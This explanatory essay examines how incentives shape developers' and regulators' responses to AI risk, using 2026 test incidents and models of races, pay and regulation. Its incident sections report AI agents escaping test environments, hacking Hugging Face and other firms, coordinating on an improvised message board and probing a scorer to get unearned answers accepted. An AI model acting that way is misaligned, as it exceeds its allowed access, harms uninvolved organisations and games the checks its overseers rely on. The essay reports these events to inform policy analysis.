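# How incentives shape institutional responses to AI risk, and how reporting, liability and funding rules can change them

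## What incentives are and how they steer attention to AI risk

An incentive is a reward or penalty that a person or organisation can expect for acting in a certain way. It may be money, status, time saved or lost, or exposure to lawsuits. An incentive structure is the full set of rewards and penalties that someone faces for each course of action. Economists use the idea to explain why capable and well-meaning institutions neglect dangers they know about. It applies to artificial intelligence (AI) because the companies that build the most capable systems, and the public bodies that oversee them, don't have enough people to work on every problem they face, and they tend to start with the problems they would be penalised for ignoring.

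### Attention is scarce

Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, argued in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) that nobody in an organisation can weigh every option and consequence. People attend to a few matters at a time, and the organisation's division of labour, procedures and reporting lines strongly influence which ones. Simon later added that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so a manager who receives ten times as many reports does not notice ten times as much.

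In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997), William Ocasio argues that what managers do depends on the issues and answers they have in mind when they decide. What they have in mind depends on their situation, such as the meeting they are in, its agenda and the figures on the screen. The company's rules, resources and relationships determine which managers attend which meetings and which issues they face there. Incentives are part of this last step because Ocasio counts among a company's rules the formal and informal ones about how people there earn status, credit and reward.

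Suppose a developer's release meeting covers the launch date, a competitor's latest model and a page of test scores. An engineer who has noticed something odd in a test log would have to get it added to the agenda, and has little reason to try if raising it would delay the launch and earn no credit. The finding may then go undiscussed even if everyone at the meeting cares about safety.

Institutional attention means what an organisation measures, discusses at senior level and spends staff time on. The theory is useful to policymakers because outsiders can check this attention using evidence such as budgets, minutes and headcounts. But Ocasio gives no figure for how large a penalty must be to shift attention, and a company can give a risk a lot of attention and still handle it badly.

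### Where incentives go wrong

One common fault in incentives is what economists call an *externality*, a cost that falls on people other than whoever decides on the activity. For example, a developer that tests a model's hacking skills on a badly sealed network puts strangers' servers at risk without bearing the cost of that risk.

*Information asymmetry* is a situation in which one party knows much more about a risk than those who oversee it. In AI, the better-informed party is usually the developer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes frontier AI companies as holding much of the relevant technical expertise. It describes SB 53, California's frontier AI law, as a way to get evidence from them.

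A *principal-agent problem* is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your aims when you cannot fully observe what they do. A board has one if it tells its researchers to put safety first but sees only their release dates and test scores. (The word "agent" has another sense in computing, where an AI agent is a model that carries out a task through a long series of actions with little human steering.)

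*Moral hazard* means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. A developer has less reason to pay for monitoring if its insurer covers any break-in by its models and charges the same premium whatever precautions the developer takes. Unlike with an externality, the party bearing the loss has agreed to do so and can therefore attach conditions.

A *structural intervention* is a rule that changes rewards and penalties, or who holds which information, instead of appealing to people's values. One example is a law that fines a developer for hiding a serious incident. *Moral pressure* covers appeals, criticism, pledges and resignations that have no legal or contractual consequence. In 2026, major AI companies signed an agreement to develop AI responsibly. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* notes that the agreement is nonbinding, so it counts as moral pressure.

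### The parties

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. US state laws set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations. The developers relevant to the events below are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Their investors supply the capital for computing and expect a return. The developers' staff usually see a problem before anyone else, and they depend on the company for their pay.

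Outside evaluators test the models or investigate what went wrong. They include private contractors such as the security firm Irregular, independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Most need the developer's permission to see anything important. Insurers take on part of a developer's possible losses for a fee, and can raise the fee or refuse coverage.

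On the public side, legislators write the rules, regulators apply them, and courts decide who pays after harm. In the United States, state attorneys general also investigate companies and bring cases on the public's behalf. Businesses and individuals who never chose to deal with a developer bear some of the harm when its tests go wrong, as the company Hugging Face did in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

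In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it puts on its public products. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release.

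*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes the warnings, citing OpenAI's own technical report. Around the end of May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and exchanging messages on an improvised board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. The staff on call traced it to the agents and decided that the test did not need to stop.

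The core of the attack on Hugging Face began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face noticed it first. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) that an autonomous AI system had entered part of its infrastructure, that it had more than 17,000 recorded events to go through, and that it had informed law enforcement. It did not know whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI had an internal alert on 19 July and found evidence that its own agents were responsible on 20 July, about a week after the attack peaked. It admitted this publicly on 21 July.

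The scale of the attack emerged more slowly. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had asked to investigate, identified 1,200 agents that had sent one another 70,000 messages, and found that 700 of them later took part in the attack. Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, and that they also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site, which many other companies build on. The same access might have done far more damage at a hospital or a bank.

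OpenAI's explanation changed as others examined the evidence. On 21 July, OpenAI said the models had been after the solutions to the test. On 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own 37-page report, METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis that gave a different motive. According to that analysis, the agents could already produce answers they had not earned, and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that it would accept them. The two groups could correct the record because OpenAI had given them about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. But OpenAI also limited their work to events between 7 and 13 July, which excluded the 27 June alert and the decision to carry on. The investigators praised the investigation as a precedent, but it still shows information asymmetry, because OpenAI controlled what they could examine.

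### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's admission led its competitor Anthropic to check its own records, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review began on 23 July. Staff searched 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything. The models had reached these systems without forcing their way out of the tests. Irregular had built the tests, and neither it nor Anthropic knew that a misconfiguration had left them open to the internet.

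Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, which it found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It disclosed the fourth case on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation, which had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. It now concluded that the models had misread evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had pursued the task recklessly.

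In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

Meta confirmed a similar intrusion on 5 August (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). The news outlet The Information had reported it first (Osmonbekov, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, 2026), and Meta promised a full retrospective once it had the facts.

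Google took the longest to disclose publicly. Its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, during a test that Irregular ran. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), Irregular says it notified the developers concerned in late July. Google contacted the affected companies but made nothing public until the *Wall Street Journal* asked in September, about seven weeks after that notification. *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (Anews, 2026) reports Google's reasons, which were that nobody had been harmed and that the model had stopped each time once it recognised a real system. Jack Cable, who runs an AI security start-up, objected that models were leaving their bounds and carrying out real attacks, regardless of the damage.

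How far incentives explain all this is debatable. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who has since sued OpenAI, blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, while OpenAI says every major AI lab has had the same problem. OpenAI's answer does not settle much, because four companies might share a hard technical problem or, equally, incentives that make close monitoring of tests look like a poor use of staff.

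Anthropic's dates are more informative. It took a day to find three intrusions, the earliest of which had been in its records since April, so a lack of ability had not held it back. Anthropic learned what to look for from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. The disclosure also meant that Anthropic would face worse consequences if it were later found not to have looked. The dates don't show how much each effect mattered, and a reporting rule would have both.

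Google's seven weeks of silence are easier to interpret. The company already had the information, and it faced no consequences for staying silent as long as nobody outside asked.

OpenAI shifted its attention quickly once the Hugging Face break-in was public. By early August it had spent 3 million GPU hours (hours of work by specialised AI chips) on its investigation, according to a talk by two of its staff reported in Fortune (2026). It had also tightened its controls, in its own words "at the cost of research velocity", and it delayed the release of a new model, Astra. The computing time, slower research and delayed release help to explain why nobody had imposed such controls before.

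Outsiders also responded. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told Osmonbekov that companies now gave security more weight when choosing a technology supplier. The Pennsylvania Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that a coalition of 15 states had demanded transparency from OpenAI. In a letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations, which would be structural interventions.

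### The order of work

Anyone designing or judging such a measure does best to work out first what a developer gains and loses by being careful, and then what regulators and legislators would gain and lose by making developers careful. The choice of instrument is best left until later. This makes it possible to look for risks that an organisation's structure leads it to overlook, as when OpenAI's staff passed over the alert of 27 June, and to estimate how much moral pressure can achieve before anyone resorts to law.

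It makes sense to match an instrument to the fault only after that. A reporting mandate addresses missing information, and whether it covers an event like the Hugging Face break-in depends on its wording. Liability and insurance rules put the cost of harm back on whoever caused it. Other measures determine who chooses and pays the inspector, what conditions come with public money, and how the law protects and rewards employees who report. The last step is to check whether attention has shifted and whether the shift lasts after news coverage fades.

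## Working out what an AI developer gains and loses by being careful

Mapping a developer's incentives works best one decision at a time, because a company may be careful in general and still have reasons to skip a particular precaution. When OpenAI's staff considered the alert of 27 June, for example, stopping the test would have immediately interrupted their colleagues' work, while continuing it exposed outsiders to a danger that might never materialise and that the staff would not face themselves.

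The first step is to list everyone who can reward or punish the developer for the decision. The next is to estimate, for each of them, what the developer would gain or lose by being careful, how likely that is, how soon it would happen and who inside the company would feel it. Timing matters because a small loss that the engineers feel this week can affect the decision more than a much larger one that the shareholders may feel in three years.

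### Where the pressure comes from

Anthropic's planned stock listing has made many of these pressures visible. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the registration document for an initial public offering (IPO), which is a company's first sale of shares to the public. It filed the S-1 publicly on 26 October.

Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 without being tied to long-term contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Customers this large could hurt a developer by leaving after a security failure, but they could also leave because it released an improved model three months after a rival did.

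A developer that pauses risks falling behind its rivals. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, but said the lead might not last because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the filing that Anthropic will not slow development on its own. He adds that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless its models help build their successors.

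Investors expect growth, and Anthropic has already committed much of the money that growth is supposed to bring in. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. One set of agreements, with SpaceX, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Three months at that rate would cost more than half of Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that Anthropic's customers mostly pay by use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Delaying a model therefore reduces revenue without reducing costs much.

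The financial pressure on Anthropic comes from what it has promised to pay in later years and from expectations of growth, rather than from a current shortage of cash. Mowshowitz calculates that the company took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of 2026 and has $131 billion on hand. It reported a loss of $80.7 billion for those six months, but most of that came from revaluing notes that convert into shares, because the shares had become more valuable. Revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz describes as a slowdown.

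A stock listing can make a company more or less careful. Public shareholders watch quarterly results, which gives managers a reason to avoid delays. But a company selling shares must also disclose what could go wrong, and it is legally liable for those statements, according to the website The State of AI. Anthropic's risk disclosures fill 93 of 335 pages, against 38 pages for SpaceX, Boston 25 News reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The length is weak evidence of care, because companies commonly list a great many risks, as IPO expert Jay Ritter told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and because a warning in a prospectus helps to protect a company from investors who later say it hid the danger. Shareholders may have less influence at Anthropic than at other companies, since Mowshowitz expects a special class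 of share to keep its founders largely in control.

Staff have some power because they are hard to replace and can easily move to a competitor. California, where many of them work, does not enforce non-compete clauses (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). A reputation for safety can therefore help with hiring. The State of AI reports that Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, joined because of the company's reputation for safety and found the safety work sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving ahead. But employees don't always use their power to push for caution. In 2023, more than 700 people at OpenAI threatened to quit after the board tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman.

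The last source of pressure is the risk of lawsuits, and Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that people could sue it over harm its models cause. But a lawsuit requires someone to notice the harm, trace it to the developer and prove the connection, so developers won't have to pay for every accident they cause. When Claude models broke into real organisations during tests, the first two that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing.

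### A race between two companies

A simple game shows how these pressures can lead two companies to take a risk that neither would choose if they decided together. The figures are invented and are in billions of dollars.

Two companies share a market worth 100. Each chooses to be careful or to go fast. They get 50 each if they make the same choice, but if only one goes fast, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each company that goes fast adds a 1% chance of an accident that does 5,000 in harm. The company responsible can lose at most 100 of that, because that is all it has. Economists call such a company *judgment-proof*.

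The expected cost of going fast is the chance of the accident multiplied by the loss. For the company, that is 1% of 100, or 1. For society as a whole it is 1% of 5,000, or 50, so other people bear 49 of the 50. Subtracting the company's own expected cost from its revenue gives these results:

| | Company B is careful | Company B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A is careful** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 20, B gets 79 |
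| **Company A goes fast** | A gets 79, B gets 20 | A gets 49, B gets 49 |

Going fast raises company A's revenue from 50 to 80 if company B is careful, and from 20 to 50 if B also goes fast. A gains 30 in revenue at a cost of 1 whatever B does, so it goes fast. B reasons the same way, and each ends up with 49, although each would have had 50 if both had been careful. Society faces an expected harm of 100, as much as the whole market is worth.

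This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen differently. It helps explain why the heads of several AI companies have called for a coordinated slowdown while their companies keep racing. A company that slows down alone drops from 49 to 20.

The game also gives a rough idea of how large a penalty would have to be to deter a company from going fast. Going fast leaves the company 29 better off, so a fine for going fast would have to exceed 29. A penalty imposed only after an accident would have to be far larger, because accidents are rare. At a 1% chance of an accident, the company would have to stand to lose more than 3,000. Doubling its possible loss from 100 to 200 would raise its expected loss only from 1 to 2, and it would still go fast.

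Several assumptions make the result look more certain than it is. In the game, the public gains nothing from getting better AI sooner. The game also has only one round. Real companies compete repeatedly and could respond to a rival's recklessness by speeding up too, and that threat might persuade both to hold back. Each would need to see how carefully the other was testing, but even OpenAI's and Anthropic's own staff took weeks or months to learn what had happened in their tests. The most important assumption is that speed wins customers, which does not hold for every kind of risk.

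### Pay and promotion inside the company

The game treats each company as a single decision-maker. In practice, a board has a principal-agent problem with its staff, because it can measure some of their work much better than the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why rewarding the measurable part can backfire. In one of their examples, teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores may spend more time on what the test covers and less on encouraging curiosity or teaching clear writing.

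At an AI developer, the measurable task might be getting a model released on time with good scores. The other might be reading through test logs for signs of trouble, where an employee who finds nothing looks much like one who didn't look. Suppose the company pays a fixed wage plus a bonus, α₁, for each unit of measured output. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the best bonus for the employer is:

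α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ is what a little more effort on the measured task is worth to the employer, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring or unpleasant as the employee does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how strongly effort on one task makes further effort on the other more tiring or unpleasant. The employee's dislike of uncertain pay is r, and σ₁² is the amount of chance in the measurement.

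The most important part of the formula is C₁₂/C₂₂, the amount of unmeasured work the employee drops for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose an extra hour on the release is worth 10 to the company, an extra hour on the logs is worth 16, and each extra hour on the release takes half an hour away from the logs. If the measurement is exact, the formula's denominator equals 1 and the best bonus is 10 − 16 × ½ = 2. It would be 10 if the two tasks did not compete, and zero if an extra hour on the logs were worth 20. A noisy measure or a more cautious employee would reduce any positive bonus.

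Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that when a project is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer should pay a fixed wage and no bonus. This assumes that people will do some of the work without extra pay, which seems reasonable for engineers who care about safety. The employer can also give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. Holmström's Nobel Prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes a similar move from pay alone to a wider set of tools for directing people's work.

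Most of the evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from sales forces and fast-food chains. For example, electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople where it was hard to measure what each one sold. That fits the theory, but these businesses are quite different from AI safety work. Still, the theory implies that rewarding safety through a score would give staff a reason to neglect whatever the score leaves out.

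Fixing the bonuses would not end the race, however, because B₂ is the value of safety work to the employer. In the game, a careful choice saves the company only 1 of the 50 it saves society, so a developer with bonuses that perfectly served its own interests could still go fast.

### What else pushes care down

Trout lists several further reasons why frontier developers may take too little care. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company and recommends compulsory insurance, has an interest in finding problems that insurers could solve, but the list draws mainly on older economic research about accidents and competition. Perhaps surprisingly, the list does not put judgment-proofness first. Trout estimates that the largest developers could pay damages of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers would cover, although the accident in the game is 250 times as large.

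Trout thinks the race for market share matters more. In 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times, which makes sense only if they expected the market to become enormous. Developers therefore spend money on whatever helps them win that market, and preventing rare disasters seldom does. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports that companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. This evidence supports the claim of neglect but does not settle it, because the reports cover only a handful of cases and the survey records opinion.

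Fear of failure can make the race worse. Trout draws on an economic model by Evans and Gilpatric, in which a company spends less on care when poor profits are more likely than an accident to make it fail, because the spending makes failure more likely. Studies of other industries have found less safe products or more workplace injuries at companies with thin margins, though a shortage of money could also explain this. Trout's 2025 description of start-ups spending their cash quickly fits Anthropic less well now.

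Safety research creates *spillovers*, benefits that go to companies that did not pay for it. A technique for controlling an untrustworthy model costs a lot to discover but little to copy. If it costs 3 to develop and saves each of four developers 1, their combined savings of 4 exceed the cost, but a company that develops it alone loses 2. Trout infers from this that developers do too little basic safety research. Evidence from other fields is mixed. One study found that industries with fewer competitors invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted it.

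Developers also share a reputation. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry, including operators that had done nothing wrong. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. In the game, if an accident also reduced the rival's payoff by 50, each fast choice would add 0.5 to the rival's expected losses. The company making the choice has no reason to count that loss. American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, but only after Three Mile Island.

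Even well-meaning developers face this problem. Trout applies the *unilateralist's curse*, the idea that when several well-meaning groups can each take a dangerous step alone, whether it is taken depends on the group that most underestimates the danger. If each of five developers independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a model safe, the chance that at least one does so is about 23%.

Overconfidence makes such mistakes more likely. Founders of technology companies tend to be more optimistic and more willing to take risks than other people, and venture capital rewards them for it. The developer that moves fastest is therefore likely to be one that underestimates the danger, and a penalty based on harm may not deter it. In the game, where the chance of an accident is 1%, a company that had to pay for the full harm of 5,000 would expect to pay 50 for going fast. That is more than the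 30 it would gain, so it would choose to be careful. But a founder who believed the chance was 0.1% would expect to pay only 5 and would still go fast. A fine for going fast, charged whether or not an accident happened, would not depend on the founder's estimate.

Finally, companies have less to fear from a disaster if they expect the government to rescue them. A government may bail out an industry that it considers vital to the economy or national security, or pay for the clean-up and help the victims itself. The effect is probably small compared with that of the race. If a company in the game expected the government to cover half its loss, its expected cost would fall from 1 to 0.5, but even 1 was too low to matter. Trout also found that BP and its partners received little such help after the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in 2010, and points out that a disaster followed by harsh regulation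 is less likely to end in a bailout.

### When being careful pays

Trout draws a distinction that limits much of this argument, between *product accidents*, whose victims are the developer's own customers, and *non-product accidents*, whose victims are outsiders. Customers who know that a product is unreliable will pay less for it or buy another one, so the market rewards care. For example, competition gives developers a reason to stop their chatbots from making things up, because a developer that succeeded would win business from banks and other cautious customers.

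There is some evidence that business customers care about AI risk. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe uncertainty about AI risk as a major barrier to companies' use of AI, and report that some suppliers have promised to cover customers' losses without limit to keep up sales. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that businesses want models they can understand and control, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). The suppliers' promises are better evidence than Amodei's claim, because the suppliers put their own money at risk, while Amodei has an obvious interest in his claim being true.

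Investors may also reward care. Tomei and colleagues value an AI investment as its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of the return multiplied by the investor's dislike of risk. If two projects each have an expected return of 100 but have standard deviations of 40 and 20, an investor whose dislike of risk is 0.5 values the first at 80 and the second at 90. During a boom, investors worry less about risk, so the difference shrinks. The calculation leaves out harm to outsiders unless the company expects to pay for it.

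*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a more detailed model to show that competition can even produce more safety spending than an industry would choose for itself. One *upstream* provider supplies an AI model to several competing *downstream* firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms then decide how much safety training to add, and finally they compete for customers. Only the firms pay when the AI model gives bad advice or offends someone.

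Safety training lowers a firm's costs because it means fewer accidents. Tsoy finds that each firm aims for a total amount of safety training equal to:

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here b is the size of the accident costs that training can reduce, β is how quickly they fall as training increases, λ is the price of training, and A is how much profit the firm gains when its costs fall. Lower costs also let a firm take sales from its competitors, which is a gain for the firm but not for the industry, so A is larger for a single firm than for the industry as a whole. With five firms selling fairly similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), A is about 2.3 times as large. If β is 1, each firm aims for roughly 1.5 times the training that would maximise the industry's profit.

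The provider may instead invest too little in safety training, even when the firms together would pay for more, because each firm bargains with it separately. The training helps every firm that uses the model, but the provider profits from it only by charging them more. If the provider has half the bargaining power and charges by subscription, it pays the full cost and gets half the gain. Tsoy doesn't conclude that it always underinvests, because strong competition also makes the firms more eager for a safer model, which raises the fee they will accept.

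Tsoy's result compares downstream firms' safety with what would suit the industry's profit, so it does not mean that these firms are safer than the public needs. Even Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents. The model covers frequent, smaller errors that become rarer as a developer adds training data, and it explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

In the game, going fast pays as long as the fast company's share of the market is above 51. If customers valued safety enough to cut that share from 80 to 50, both companies would choose to be careful and no regulator would need to intervene. But customers can only do this for dangers they can see and have reason to care about. In 2025, Trout gave the example of a catastrophic non-product accident in which a model escaped during testing and committed cybercrimes before anyone shut it down. OpenAI's agents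 did something similar the next year, and no customer could have foreseen it by comparing products.

Developers sometimes accept delays. The Los Angeles Times reported in late September 2026 that OpenAI had held back a new model after it did poorly in safety evaluations, and that Altman had signalled the company would not go ahead with its stock listing while safety risks were mounting. Both decisions came about two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. They are evidence that a developer will give up revenue for safety when outsiders are watching closely, but little evidence of what it would do without that scrutiny.

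## Working out what regulators and legislators gain and lose by acting

If developers are most careful when outsiders are watching, it matters whether governments have reasons to watch. The method used to map a developer's incentives also works for government decisions, such as whether a governor signs a bill. Officials rarely gain or lose much money by acting on AI risk, but they can gain or lose votes, reputation, allies and later jobs. Political scientists and economists have described four pressures on these decisions, and each makes it harder to act on a risk that has not yet caused mass harm.

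### Voters reward relief more than prevention

Politicians get little credit for disasters that don't happen. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared the votes of about 3,100 US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in those counties in the three years before each election. It separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. The study adjusted for national swings and followed each county over time, so lasting differences between counties could not explain the results.

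Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of a county's vote. Nationally, that is one extra vote for about every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on votes, but raising it by 1%, or $6.7 million, reduced damage over the next election cycle by about $49.4 million, which is $7.37 for each dollar spent. With later years included, the figure is about $15. This is an average, and the next dollar would probably prevent less damage if the government had already funded the most urgent projects. Despite these returns, the government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

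Healy and Malhotra found little support for the usual explanation that voters are short-sighted. Voters ignored even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for work such as clearing a town's debris.

Voters may still want prevention. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% would put relief first. When shown an imaginary governor's record, respondents rewarded spending on prevention more than spending on relief. But the survey told people what the governor had done, and real voters may never hear about a flood wall that held, so the two studies are compatible. Politicians may also misread the public. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters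 care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think voters care more about relief.

For AI, this predicts too little prevention until something makes the danger visible. A *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, might be enough if voters heard about it.

### Officials avoid blame

Officials also worry about what happens to them if something goes wrong. According to an LSE review of political scientist Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game*, the hunt for scapegoats leads people to weigh possible losses more heavily than equal gains and to handle risk inflexibly.

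An invented example shows how political incentives can delay a law. A governor would lose 5 points of political support by signing a safety bill, because companies would object. If the governor vetoed it and a disaster followed, the governor would lose 100 points from the blame, but a disaster before the end of the term seems only 2% likely. The expected loss from a veto is 2 points, so the governor vetoes the bill. Then a near miss makes the news. A disaster now seems 10% likely, and the governor would lose 150 points because nobody could claim to be surprised. The expected loss from a veto rises to 15 points, so the governor signs, even though the actual danger may not have changed.

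Officials can avoid blame without reducing risk. *Risk regulation under pressure* (Hood and Rothstein, 2001) examined how six British systems of risk regulation responded to demands for openness. Only half came under substantial pressure. Their responses varied, but the overall pattern fitted an explanation that stressed preventing blame. So after an AI incident, officials are likely to act quickly and to say that someone else should have acted sooner.

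### Industries organise more easily than the public

The economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups organise more easily than large ones. If a safety rule would cost five developers $1 billion and save 300 million people $3 billion, each developer stands to lose $200 million and will hire lobbyists. Each member of the public stands to gain $10, which is too little to justify spending an afternoon reading the bill.

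George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), concluded that industries generally acquire their own regulation and that it mainly benefits them. This became the theory of *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks and where railway journeys were too long for trucks to compete much. They were also looser where the roads were better, so industry pressure was not the only influence.

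Sam Peltzman, an economist who later broadened the theory, argued in ProMarket (2021) that it is better at explaining how regulators behave than why governments create them. Industries often fight new rules. Peltzman also saw how quickly the politics of regulation could change. In 1971, while he was working for the White House, Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, killed a plan to deregulate road and rail freight because truckers and their union had frightened too many members. Four years later, as president, Ford made the same reform a priority, and within five years all of it was law. By then the railways' losses were costing Congress billions, and inflation had made lower freight prices attractive to politicians.

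Peltzman concluded that major change comes when the existing arrangement is no longer politically viable, whether or not the industry wants change. The industry then helps shape the new rules. If AI follows this pattern, developers will block or weaken rules while the danger seems remote, then try to influence the wording once some rule looks inevitable.

### Legislators wait for complaints

Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984) compared two ways for Congress to oversee government agencies. In a *police patrol*, legislators examine a sample of agencies' work on their own initiative. With a *fire alarm*, they set up procedures that let other people complain. According to Wikisum's summary, *McCubbins and Schwartz*, they argued that Congress rationally prefers alarms, partly because a complaint identifies who has been wronged. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) point out that answering a complaint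 also makes a committee look good to voters and interest groups, although they add that committees spend considerable resources on monitoring too.

Legislators face a similar choice over AI developers. They can wait for complaints or pay for routine inspections. Waiting for complaints works only if somebody notices the harm and knows whom to complain about, which was not always the case in the incidents of 2026. If a risk has not yet hurt anyone, legislators are likely to hear of it late unless an insider speaks up or they pay for inspections.

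### California before and after the incidents

California makes a good test because one governor, Gavin Newsom, faced similar proposals before and after the incidents of 2026. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made the largest developers undergo outside safety audits, build a "kill switch" to shut down their models and face clearer legal liability. Several of the largest developers fiercely opposed it, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but argued that the bill could hold back innovation.

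The veto fits the theories of blame and of organised industry, because the harm was hypothetical and the opponents were powerful. But none of the four pressures explains why the legislature passed the bill, or why its author was Scott Wiener, a senator whose San Francisco district is home to the most prominent AI companies.

Newsom also asked a group of experts for advice, which they published as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). SB 53, the narrower law he signed that year, requires developers to publish their safety plans and report only very severe incidents. It does not require outside audits, although CalMatters reported that the experts' draft had suggested independent evaluation. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying.

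The first serious test of SB 53 went badly. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company itself raised the alarm. State officials said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

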